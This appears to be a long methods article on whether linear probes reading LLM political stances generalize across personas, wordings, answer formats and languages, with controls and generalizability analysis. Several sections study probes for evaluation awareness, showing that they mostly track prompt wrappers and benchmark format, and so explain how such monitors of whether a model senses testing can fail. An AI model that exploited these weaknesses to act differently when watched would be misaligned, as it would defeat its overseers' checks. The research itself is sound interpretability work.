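| Statement | Default stance | Default score | Score in new format | Persona's stance | Score under persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax large fortunes | support | +2 | +5 | oppose | −2 |
| Raise the minimum wage | support | +1 | +4 | oppose | −1 |
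| Relax pollution rules | oppose | −1 | +2 | support | +1 |
| Privatize the railways | oppose | −2 | +1 | support | +2 |

In the new format, every score is 3 points higher. Both supported policies still score above both opposed ones, so the ranking has transferred and AUROC is still 1.0. But the threshold of zero no longer separates them, because every score is now above it. The probe therefore classifies all four policies as supported, and its accuracy is only 50%.

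This happens with real probes. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best cutoff on the probe's estimated probability of truth ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the writing styles. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in one collection, but it caught only 19–34% in another. Tam's unexplained offset on neutral sentence openings may be another case.

Subtracting the average score in B would fix the invented example, but only because the model supports exactly half the policies. If it supported all four, the same correction would make the probe misread two of them as opposed. Tuning the threshold on labeled examples from B is safer, but it tests the probe and the recalibration together. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, kept the threshold fixed on new datasets for this reason.

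Whether a threshold failure matters depends on what the probe is for. A ranking is enough to find which of fifty policies a model favors most, but to say whether the model supports a particular wealth tax, we need a zero point that separates support from opposition.

Under the persona, the stances and the scores have both reversed. The same scores give an AUROC of 1.0 against the persona's stances and 0 against the default stances. Both calculations are correct, because the probe tracks the persona perfectly but fails completely as a measure of a view that persists beneath the persona. A probe whose scores had stayed at +2, +1, −1 and −2 would get the opposite results. The researcher therefore has to choose which stances to use as labels before looking at the scores.

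An AUROC far below 0.5 is informative. Ying and colleagues built a dataset whose prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, which let them label true statements as lies. A probe fitted on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to detect truth with the sign reversed.

Few personas reverse all of the model's stances, and when a persona reverses only some, a probe can score well without tracking the changes at all. Suppose a persona changes the model's stance on 20 statements out of 100. A probe that always outputs the model's default stance will be right about the persona's stance 80% of the time, but wrong on all 20 statements where it changed. The researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged statements. If a persona takes the same side on every statement,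 AUROC can't be computed, because there are no pairs of statements with opposite stances to rank.

### Controls

Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization, which is a lenient standard. A probe at 0.55 ranks only 55 out of 100 pairs correctly, and a probe can score much higher than that without detecting a stance. Each of the following controls rules out a different way this could happen.

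Kim and colleagues ran a shuffled-label control on their politicians' scores. If the procedure is sound, a probe refitted on shuffled labels should score near chance, as it did for Mishra and colleagues (0.488). A higher score means something in the procedure produces good results by itself.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how well chance alone scores on probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model senses that it is being tested. The usual score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer, in either direction. Because this picks the best of dozens of layers and allows both signs, even a meaningless direction will score above zero. Noël took a published set of paired prompts, randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive one, and rebuilt the direction. Across four models and two prompt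 layouts, these scrambled directions reached 70–116% of the published scores, so the chance level was far above zero.

**Control tasks.** Shuffling the labels also destroys the misleading patterns in the data, so a probe that has only learned which topics the model tends to support will still easily beat the shuffled-label baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed random labels that keep some structure. To test part-of-speech probes, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so a probe could only learn the tags by memorizing words. They called the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy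 on the real tags was much weaker evidence about what the activations encode.

For an opinion probe, it is natural to assign random control labels by topic. For example, the researcher might label every statement on immigration "support" and every statement on railways "oppose", then fit the probe in A and test it in B. If these labels transfer nearly as well as the real ones, the original result may be topic recognition. This risk is greater in a transfer test than elsewhere, because A and B usually cover the same topics and a probe that recognizes them will seem to generalize well.

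A complementary control shuffles the real labels within each topic, which preserves how often the model supports statements on that topic but breaks the link between labels and individual statements. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both kinds of control on activations from a model's written reasoning, grouping them by position in the reasoning instead of by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had an AUROC 0.284 higher on average than probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, so they had learned more than where in the reasoning an activation came from.

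**Random directions and random models.** If two sets of prompts differ grossly, for instance in length or format, many directions will separate them to some extent. Scoring the activations along random directions shows how much. Noël also ran this control, and on Noël's own prompts it was stricter than shuffled labels. The real direction scored below random directions in six of seven models, but below shuffled labels in only three. The choice of control therefore affects how strict the test is. Bao and colleagues randomized the model instead. With random weights in Llama 3.1 8B, probes for true statements about animals had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, against 1.0 with the trained weights, so the probes couldn't have created the distinction from the words alone.

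Another control is to fit a probe with the same labels on a separate text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers for purposes such as search. The encoder probe is then tested on the same prompts from B, including the persona instruction. If it does as well as the opinion probe, the text is enough to explain the result, and we need not suppose that the opinion probe reads the stance of the model under study. Gilg and colleagues used this control for their preference probe. They caution that an encoder probe trained on a model's preferences may also pick up some evaluation, and an instruction to lie did reverse the encoder probe's readings of true and false statements.

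A text baseline takes less compute if it only counts words or letter sequences. Tsatsos fitted a classifier of this kind on a set of prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). It reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from another source, the classifier scored 0.640 and the weakest probe 0.669. Because a probe's lead over the text baseline can nearly disappear in a new framing, the baseline has to be tested on B too.

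If a persona's preferences correlate at 0.4 with the default ones, a probe that ignores the persona and exactly reproduces the default preferences will also correlate at 0.4 with the persona's. Gilg and colleagues therefore compare their probe's score on each persona with the correlation between that persona's preferences and the default ones, rather than with zero.

Because measured preferences are noisy, a probe can slightly beat the correlation between the default's measured preferences and the persona's without tracking the persona. If the true correlation is 0.5 and a fifth of the variance in each set of measurements is noise, the measured correlation is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. A probe that has averaged out the noise and recovered the true default preferences will correlate with the persona's measured preferences at $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.45$. The most telling test is a persona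 whose preferences correlate negatively with the default's, because this kind of noise can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one.

### Holding out a whole type of framing

One way to fix a probe that fails in B is to add examples from B to its training data. Mishra and colleagues trained on all four writing styles, which raised the AUROC on the three styles other than textbook prose by 0.061 on average. This may well be the right approach for someone who needs a probe for those four styles. But since the probe has now been trained on all four, the improvement isn't evidence of how it would perform on a fifth.

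The same problem arises with an ordinary random split. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes two probes for whether a prompt is a test or a real request. The researchers trained the first on benchmark questions and casual requests, which differed in format as well as purpose, and tested it on data in other formats. They trained the second on a pool in which tests and real requests each appeared in both formats, holding out a random fifth for testing. Success on that fifth shows that a linear probe can find the distinction when format isn't a clue, but not that the probe would work in a format missing from the pool.

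A better approach is to leave out each source of data in turn, train on the others, and test on the one left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this for classifiers of malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time and, in a coarser version, one category of attack at a time. *Latent Undertow* applied the same procedure to probes, using 29 datasets. An opinion researcher can do the same with types of framing, for example by training on paraphrases, answer formats and languages, then testing on personas.

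Related items must be on the same side of the train/test split. Mishra and colleagues kept the true and false versions of each medical fact together. Tsatsos merged 18 types of prompt into 8 groups, so that "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" were always both in training or both in the test. Every paraphrase and translation of a political statement, such as the one about the wealth tax, should also be on the same side. Otherwise the probe can memorize the answer for one version and apply it to another.

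How much to hold out depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Gilg and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 tasks and varied how many personas it covered. As the number rose from one to four, the probe's average correlation with the preferences of a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Training on more personas can therefore help a probe generalize to an unseen one, and the test is still valid as long as the test persona is left out. But the probe had still seen other personas. To claim that a probe generalizes to personas as such, a researcher would have to leave every persona prompt out of both training and the choice of layer.

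## Does the reading survive new wording and a new answer format?

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing rewording for political statements. They fitted probes on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They suspected that a single left–right scale mixes different kinds of political views, since a party like France's National Front can count as far right while backing left-wing economic policies. So they used four scales from 8values, an online political quiz: economic (equality versus markets), diplomatic (global cooperation versus the nation), civil (liberty versus authority), and society (progress versus tradition).

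To create training statements, Hu and colleagues took 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that rates the slant of news outlets, and told GPT-4o to comment on each as an assistant that supports, for example, a progressive tax or a flat tax. This gave them about 10,000 statements, each labeled with its assigned side. They then fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for each scale at every layer.

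With the best layer for each scale, the probes' accuracy on held-out statements averaged 0.92 to 0.96 across the four scales, depending on the model. Accuracy was lowest on the civil scale, at 0.85 to 0.92. Directions found by subtracting class means were less accurate, averaging 0.64 to 0.92.

GPT-4o wrote the held-out statements too, so a probe could have relied on GPT-4o's habits of phrasing. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on statements based on the 8values questionnaire and an AllSides quiz. On Llama 3 8B, the probes for the separate scales stayed accurate. A probe fitted with a single left–right label did decently on GPT-4o's statements but was less accurate on the new ones. One possible reason is that the directions for the four scales don't align inside the model. Under one of the other fitting methods, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority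 (right) had a cosine of 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 in layer 28.

This is good evidence that a political probe can carry over to statements from another source. But as with Tam's tweets, the labels record the slant of a text, so the probe carried over as a detector of slant.

### A template that ends in "The leaning is"

Hu and colleagues also varied the template around the economic statements from the new sources. They started with the bare statement, then added the instruction "Guess the opinion leaning", the names of the two options, and the closing words "The leaning is". From the middle layers onward, the probe worked with every template. The closing words helped most. Hu and colleagues suggest that these words reduce ambiguity and prepare the model to produce a label.

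A simpler explanation is that the training statements ended with the same closing words, so adding them at test time restored the framing the probe was fitted on. The probe's success on statements without those words is more impressive.

The prompt's closing words also affect what the probe can detect. If the prompt ends with "The leaning is", the model is about to name the side the text is on, so a high score may show only that the model can classify the statement.

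The words a model is about to write can also hide its stance. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether taxing the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or negative social impact. They then converted the activations at each of the later layers into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Without steering, the model tended toward "positive". When they steered layers 15 to 25 toward the political right, "negative" replaced it, but in the last two layers "negative" was itself replaced by "subject", probably the start of "This is a subjective question". Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern, with "neutral" instead of "subject".

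Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's output sometimes doesn't reflect its internal state. In their example, steering had put the word "negative" into that state, so it doesn't show that Mistral suppressed an opinion of its own. The example is still a reason to be careful with the last layers. If the model gives a verdict in one answer format and declines in another, a probe on those layers may miss a stance that is still readable in earlier ones.

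### The same politicians in another task

Kim and colleagues used the same prompt wording for every politician, asking the model to generate a statement by that person. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) instead asked models to reverse the letters of each politician's name, and fitted new probes. The best head's correlation with the politicians' vote scores fell from 0.85 to 0.77 on Llama 2, from 0.88 to 0.68 on Llama 3.1, and from 0.83 to 0.69 on Qwen 2.5. So these models encode political information about a named politician even when the task doesn't call for it. Because Nourji refitted the probes, these results don't show whether the original probes would have worked on the new prompt.

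Nourji also ranked the attention heads by how well each one predicted ideology. The rankings for members of the US Congress and the European Parliament correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, which Nourji takes as support for a partly shared representation of ideology across the two legislatures. However, the prompts for the two legislatures were almost identical in wording, which could explain some of the similarity. When the politicians stayed the same but the prompt changed from the political one to the letter-reversal one, the rankings correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62. The letter-reversal prompt removes the political task as well as changing the wording, so a political request in quite different words would help show how much the wording matters.

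### Changing only the wrapper

Noël ran a cleaner experiment, keeping the task text byte-identical and changing only the words around it. It concerns evaluation awareness in small open models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments. But researchers build directions for truthfulness, refusal and steering the same way, by subtracting one average activation from another.

Building a direction for evaluation awareness requires prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind. One test framing describes a trial that human supervisors are watching live, and one ordinary framing describes a private chat with a member of the public. Combining every test framing with every ordinary framing gives 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël put the same task texts into both framings and subtracted one framing's average activations from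 the other's.

Two directions built from the same wrapper pair on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). A single task text was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly (0.9925), so more tasks wouldn't have brought the pairs closer together. Noël averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens, which might have given the wrapper's own words too much weight, but using only the last token hardly changed the result (0.98 within a pair and 0.35 between pairs).

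Even the 0.37 figure is slightly inflated, because some of the 36 pairs have a framing in common. Noël attributes 27% of the directions' variance to what all the pairs share, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary framing. These percentages imply a cosine of about 0.27 for two pairs with no framing in common. If the wrapper-specific parts are unrelated, averaging the directions from very many wrappers would isolate the shared part, but the cosine between that part and a new wrapper's direction would still be only about $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$.

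A low cosine doesn't prove that two probes give different results, as the numerical example with two-number activations showed, but Noël's scores do differ. On four Qwen2.5 models, with the same test framing, the correlation between evaluation-awareness score and log model size was +0.94 with one wrapper pair, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two research groups had published opposite findings on whether larger models show more evaluation awareness, and both published values fall within the range of these correlations.

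Correlations over four models are noisy, so Noël recalculated each wrapper pair's trend separately on two halves of the scoring prompts. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller number of prompts. Each pair's trend is largely repeatable, so a researcher who used only one pair would see no sign of a problem.

Details that published methods usually leave out also affected the score. Noël implemented the same published description in 12 ways, varying details such as which layers were included, how blank tokens were treated and how line breaks were encoded. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single component.

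In this experiment the wrapper determines whether an example is positive or negative, whereas an opinion probe usually takes its labels from the statements and puts the same wrapper around supporting and opposing examples. Anything the wrapper adds equally to every activation then cancels when we subtract one class mean from the other. The figure of 0.37 therefore probably overstates how far an opinion direction would turn if "Do you agree?" became "What is your view?" It is a better guide to probes fit by contrasting two instructions, such as "argue as a liberal" and "argue as a conservative".

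### Why more test items don't help

Noël analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. The method splits the variance in scores into differences between models that hold across wrappers, differences between wrappers that hold across models, and interactions between the two, where a wrapper may raise one model's score while lowering another's. On the four Qwen2.5 models, the differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

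The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance relevant to ranking the models that comes from real differences between them. With $k$ wrappers and $n$ blocks of test items, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{k}\,\sigma^2_{\text{wrapper}} + \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \frac{1}{kn}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{\text{wrapper}}$ is the interaction between model and wrapper, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the interaction between model and test items, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means that another set of wrappers and items would rank the models the same way, while a coefficient near 0 means that the ranking depends almost entirely on which wrappers and items the researcher used.

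Set the variance between models to 1. Values of about 46 for the wrapper interaction, 3.4 for the item interaction and 5 for the remainder then reproduce Noël's coefficients. With one wrapper and one block of items,

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5} \approx 0.018$$

With unlimited items, the last two terms vanish but the 46 stays:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 46} \approx 0.021$$

With unlimited wrappers and the study's four blocks of items, the 46 vanishes instead:

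$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 3.4/4} \approx 0.54$$

A researcher who writes another thousand test questions for the same wrapper is therefore reducing the small terms and leaving the large one alone.

The usual minimum coefficient for a reliable measurement is 0.80. With the variances Noël measured on Qwen2.5, adding wrappers can't raise the coefficient that high unless the number of items grows too. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wrappers would be enough, and the estimate from the OLMo-2 family was ten. Under a stricter analysis that treats the two framings in each pair as separate choices, 56 test framings are needed. These figures are rough, since the Qwen2.5 estimates rest on four models and the single-wrapper coefficient varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the model families tested. But the wrapper interaction was larger than the item interaction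 in every family.

### How many wordings an opinion study needs

If an opinion study compares models, Noël's estimates suggest that around ten wordings is an optimistic minimum. Many opinion studies would instead compare statements within one model, for example to find which of fifty policies it favors most. The same reasoning applies with statements in place of models. Leaving aside other sources of error, the coefficient is

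$$E\rho^2(k) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sw}^2/k}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between statements and $\sigma_{sw}^2$ is the variance from wordings that move some statements' scores more than others. To reach 0.80, the study needs

$$k = 4\,\frac{\sigma_{sw}^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

wordings. If the interaction is half as large as the differences between statements, two wordings are enough. If it is five times as large, the study needs twenty. There don't seem to be published estimates of these variances for an opinion probe, but a pilot that scores fifty statements in ten wordings each would supply them.

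This number is for ranking policies. To say whether the model supports one particular tax, we also have to account for wordings that shift every score by the same amount, because such a shift can change a score's sign. Noël reports a second coefficient that does this by including the wrappers' overall effects in the denominator. It is always the same as the first or lower (0.014 for a single wrapper).

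The wordings also have to vary as much as the prompts the claim covers. Averaging over ten light paraphrases of "Do you agree?" would make the result look reliable but give little evidence about prompts that look different. Averaging also can't change what the probe measures. If a probe measures the slant of a text, its average over fifty wordings still measures slant, only more precisely. Debevc and colleagues make a similar point about questionnaires, saying that sampling hundreds of configurations doesn't reveal a hidden ideology.

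### Adding an instruction to judge the statement

The truth probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* resemble opinion probes more closely than Noël's do, because their labels come from the statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." One template contained only the sentence, and another put it between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". They fitted a probe for each template at the last token.

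On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from the two templates had little in common in the early and middle layers, and for simple facts they were almost perpendicular. The directions from several differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another. Whether the prompt contained an instruction to judge mattered much more than the instruction's wording. This is encouraging for generalization across paraphrases, but not across larger changes of format.

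Poulis and colleagues also tested the probes trained on bare statements, without retraining, on the prompts with the instruction. Accuracy on arithmetic fell, but not drastically. For simple facts, the AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers. For statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, performance differed greatly between the templates.

The bare statement ends in a period and the other template in a colon, so a probe at the last token might only be reacting to punctuation. To check this, Poulis and colleagues changed the ending to "Answer." and got almost the same direction as with the colon. When they removed the word "Answer" and kept only the question in front of the statement, the direction moved most of the way back to that of the bare statement.

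This suggests that the position of the probe matters more than the headline result implies. Putting a question before the statement did not turn the direction at the end of the statement. The direction turned only after the cue, where the model is about to give a verdict. But the cue can't be the whole explanation. When Poulis and colleagues put "Read the following sentence." or a nonsense sentence in front and kept "Answer:" at the end, the direction moved away from the bare statement's direction, but less than it did with an instruction to judge.

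Suppose the training prompts end with the statement about the wealth tax and the new prompts end with "Answer:". If the probe fails on the new prompts, the cause could be the new wording or the new token position. Researchers should apply the probe at a comparable point in both framings, such as the last token before the reply, with the same cue in front of it.

### Negated statements

Poulis and colleagues also tested negation, which changes very few words but reverses the claim. At layer 4, probes fitted on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" already separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both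 kinds of sentence.

A probe that checks whether the city belongs with the country would produce this pattern, because a match makes an affirmative sentence true and a negated one false. Measurements of the activations fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two accounted for equal shares at layer 12, and by layer 16 the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more.

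An early-layer opinion probe could fail in the same way. If it has only learned to associate wealth taxes with approval, it will also score "The government should not tax large fortunes" as something the model agrees with. A researcher who never tested negated statements wouldn't notice the error.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, studied negation in harmful and harmless claims about social groups, which are closer to opinions than facts about cities are. They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Each harmful statement was paired with a harmless one, such as "Feminists advocate equality" for a claim that feminists hate men. In one dataset the two always differed by a "not", while another also included pairs with entirely different wording. They appended "Yes" or "No" to every statement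 and fitted unsupervised probes, which use no labels and only require the "Yes" and "No" scores to be confident and add up to about 1.

One of their measures, the contradiction index, shows whether a probe accepts both a statement and its opposite:

$$\text{CI} = p_{\text{yes}}\,\bar{p}_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}\,\bar{p}_{\text{no}}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's score for the statement and $\bar{p}$ is its score for the opposite, each with the suffix shown. If the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the statement and 0.14 for the opposite, and the "No" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77, because the probe scores "Yes" high for both claims.

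In the larger models, the index differed by only 0.07 on average between the two datasets, but it changed by 0.32 when Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The probes therefore seem to respond to the meaning of "not", not just to an extra word, which is modest support for robustness to negation. The comparison covers only layers where the probe separated harmful from harmless statements with at least 0.625 accuracy, and even in the larger models only 28% of layers reached 0.75. It also doesn't show that a probe fitted only on affirmative statements would work on negated ones.

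### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

No published study seems to fit an opinion probe on multiple-choice answers and apply it unchanged to open-ended ones, or the reverse. This gap is serious because most political questionnaires use fixed options, but most users don't ask for answers in that form. Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Framing the Narrative* mentions this risk as a reason to collect open-text answers alongside a five-point agreement scale. A probe fitted on answers from such a scale could detect this tendency along with the model's stance.

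The closest political evidence comes from steering. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, fitted directions to politicians' vote scores, as Kim and colleagues had, and used them to steer a model in several tasks. The directions transferred well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating voters' choices. Zhang infers that the model encodes ideology in several partly separate structures. That would be a problem for any probe meant to work across tasks, although a direction that fails to steer an answer can still predict it.

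The best test of how format affects reading, rather than steering, again concerns evaluation awareness. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova fitted a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, matching the two sets for length. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions, for example with four lettered options. The probe classified 94.5% of these as tests. When the rewriting only made the requests more academic in tone, it classified almost none as tests. The probe was detecting the layout of a benchmark question.

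Noël's scoring prompts, which come from a standard dataset, have the same weakness. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words like "choices" in the test prompts and "write" in the ordinary requests.

Devbunova's remedy was to include both formats in both classes. A probe fitted on this mixture labeled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests, and it recognized all of the conversational examples that counted as tests. The second result is suspiciously good, because those examples were the opening turns of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, which give little sign that anyone is testing the model. The probe may have learned to recognize the benchmark's style instead. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends checking for this by measuring how well a probe can predict which dataset an example came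 from, and treating the result as suspect if the probe predicts the dataset as accurately as the concept.

A probe can still work when the format changes. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports on probes that identify which step of a math solution a model has reached. These probes were fitted on solutions with fixed labels such as "Step 1:" and transferred without retraining to free-form solutions, including some with no step markers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), an adjustment to the activations learned on multiple-choice questions raised a model's accuracy on open-ended questions about common misconceptions from 41.7% to 44.2%. On the two other sets of questions, it made almost no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. These results concern reasoning and knowledge, where the right answer doesn't depend on the format, whereas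 an opinion may depend on it.

The missing test wouldn't be hard to run. A researcher could fit a probe on open-ended replies to political statements, then apply it to prompts with lettered options, where A means "strongly agree" for half the statements and "strongly disagree" for the other half. The labels would have to come from the model's answers in each format. A probe that follows the stance should have a high AUROC in both halves. A probe that follows the letter would have a high AUROC in one half and a low one in the other, and its AUROC would be near chance if the researcher pooled the two halves.

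## Does a probe fitted in one language read the same stance in another?

A probe fitted on English statements may read support for a yearly tax on large fortunes in English and opposition in Turkish. The model may oppose the tax in Turkish. It may support the tax in both languages but encode that support along a different direction in its activations in Turkish. Or the direction may be the same but every Turkish score may be lower, so that statements the model supports fall below the threshold.

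To see how the last two differ, suppose that translating a statement changes its activation from $x$ to

$$x' = Qx + m$$

where $Q$ is a rotation and $m$ is an offset common to all Turkish statements. The English probe's score becomes $w \cdot Qx + w \cdot m + b$. With no rotation, every score moves by the same amount, $w \cdot m$, and the ranking of the statements survives. With a rotation, the right direction in Turkish is $Qw$, and the old $w$ may rank the statements badly wherever we put the threshold.

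An opinion probe's scores will almost certainly be offset between languages. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes could tell five languages apart with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding, in all six models tested. The average activation therefore differs between languages, which shifts the opinion probe's scores unless $w$ is perpendicular to that difference.

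Four measurements separate the cases. The table shows the pattern to expect from each, in its pure form.

| What happened in Turkish | Model's answers | English probe's AUROC against the Turkish answers | English probe's accuracy at the old threshold | AUROC of a probe refitted in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stance differs and the probe follows it | differ from English | high | high | high |
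| Same stance, shifted scores | match English | high | low | high |
| Same stance, another direction | match English | low | low | high |
| Stance not linearly readable | match English | low | low | low |

The model's Turkish answers have to come first, because the probe may have correctly followed a changed stance.

The last row is easy to overlook because it isn't about transfer. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) fitted probes for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages on one small multilingual model and tested each on the other 16 (272 ordered pairs). Accuracy fell as the languages' grammars grew more different (correlation −0.66). But the probes for four of the languages did no better than chance even in their own language, so they had nothing to transfer. Without a refitted probe for comparison, a researcher could mistake their failure for a rotated direction.

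### Stances do change with the language

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt in each. The scores of Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, differed significantly between languages in 53 of the 91 language pairs on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis, after correction for multiple comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 16 and 13.

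These counts measure how consistent the differences are, not how large they are. With the smaller Aya model, the languages were spread over several quadrants of the compass, with Turkish on the authoritarian right, yet only 28 pairs differed significantly on the social axis. With the 32B model, nearly all the languages fell in a tight libertarian-left cluster, yet there were almost twice as many significant pairs, probably because the model's answers varied little between wordings. For Slovenian and Spanish, the reported test result implies that the 11 scores in one language were all higher than the 11 in the other. So a model's position can shift reliably with the language without crossing to the other side of an axis.

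Compass coordinates also average over 62 propositions, so they don't show which individual stances changed, and a probe test requires that information. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked seven models about seven issues that divide countries with different languages, in both languages. In 18 of the 49 cases (36.7%), the model's stance reversed between languages. GPT-4o-mini backed Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues took a majority vote over three paraphrases at a high sampling temperature and didn't repeat any prompt in the same language, so chance may account for some of the reversals. But chance wouldn't explain why models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used.

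On ordinary policy questions, models' stances vary much less between Western European languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties. They started with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were most consistent under rewording. They found no significant difference in overall left–right stance across English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Answers did differ on a few issues, including environmental protection, which answers in German, Spanish and Italian favored more than answers in English did.

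Weeber and colleagues tested whether the languages agreed only by a coincidence of training, with a separate opinion stored for each. They fine-tuned two of the models on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version and right-wing answers in another. The answers moved almost uniformly in all five languages. If the opinions were separate, only the English answers should have moved. However, after Llama 3.1 8B was trained toward the right, its answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages.

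The two sets of results are compatible. Alali and colleagues suggest that a model prompted in Turkish draws more heavily on Turkish text, which tends to favor Türkiye's side of the islands dispute. German and Italian text have no obvious reason to differ as sharply about environmental protection. Researchers are therefore more likely to find stances that stay fixed across languages among general policy questions, and reversals among territorial disputes.

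But a model can answer differently in two languages without holding different opinions. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found that the moral judgments of 13 open models diverged considerably across six languages. The models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the human judgments were originally Chinese, which suggests that some of the divergence comes from weaker understanding of the question in other languages. Translation can also cause differences. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes how to check for this by repeating the questionnaire with independent machine translations and seeing whether the difference persists.

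Some answers will be missing. Barmettler cites a finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In Gurgurov and colleagues' data, Aya-Expanse-32B gave no usable answer to about 25 of the 62 propositions in Persian, compared with fewer than one in English. Propositions without a usable answer have no label to test a probe against.

### Steering with an English direction

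Two studies that did not examine activations give indirect evidence that models encode political content in much the same way across languages. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language usually left the personas in the same arrangement on the political compass, with a libertarian-left persona staying nearer to its own corner than to the opposite one. They think the most likely explanation is a broadly shared representation with a small offset for each language. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The differences in how well a model predicted different parties' texts were very consistent across languages.

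Gurgurov and colleagues ran 2,560 English texts, half labeled liberal and half conservative, through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a probe to each of its 1,024 attention heads. The best probe classified the texts with 0.90 accuracy. They then steered the 256 most accurate heads along the difference between the two class means while the model answered the questionnaire. The directions came only from English text, but they also moved the model's answers the intended way in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

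The number of unusable answers that steering produced varied by language and direction. At a steering strength of 25, pushing Turkish answers toward the liberal side raised the average number of unusable ones from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, which leaves less than half the questionnaire for measuring the shift. Pushing them toward the conservative side produced almost none. In Romanian, the conservative push produced more unusable answers than the liberal push (25.6 against 4.5), while neither direction added many in Slovenian or English. This suggests that the vector doesn't do the same thing in every language.

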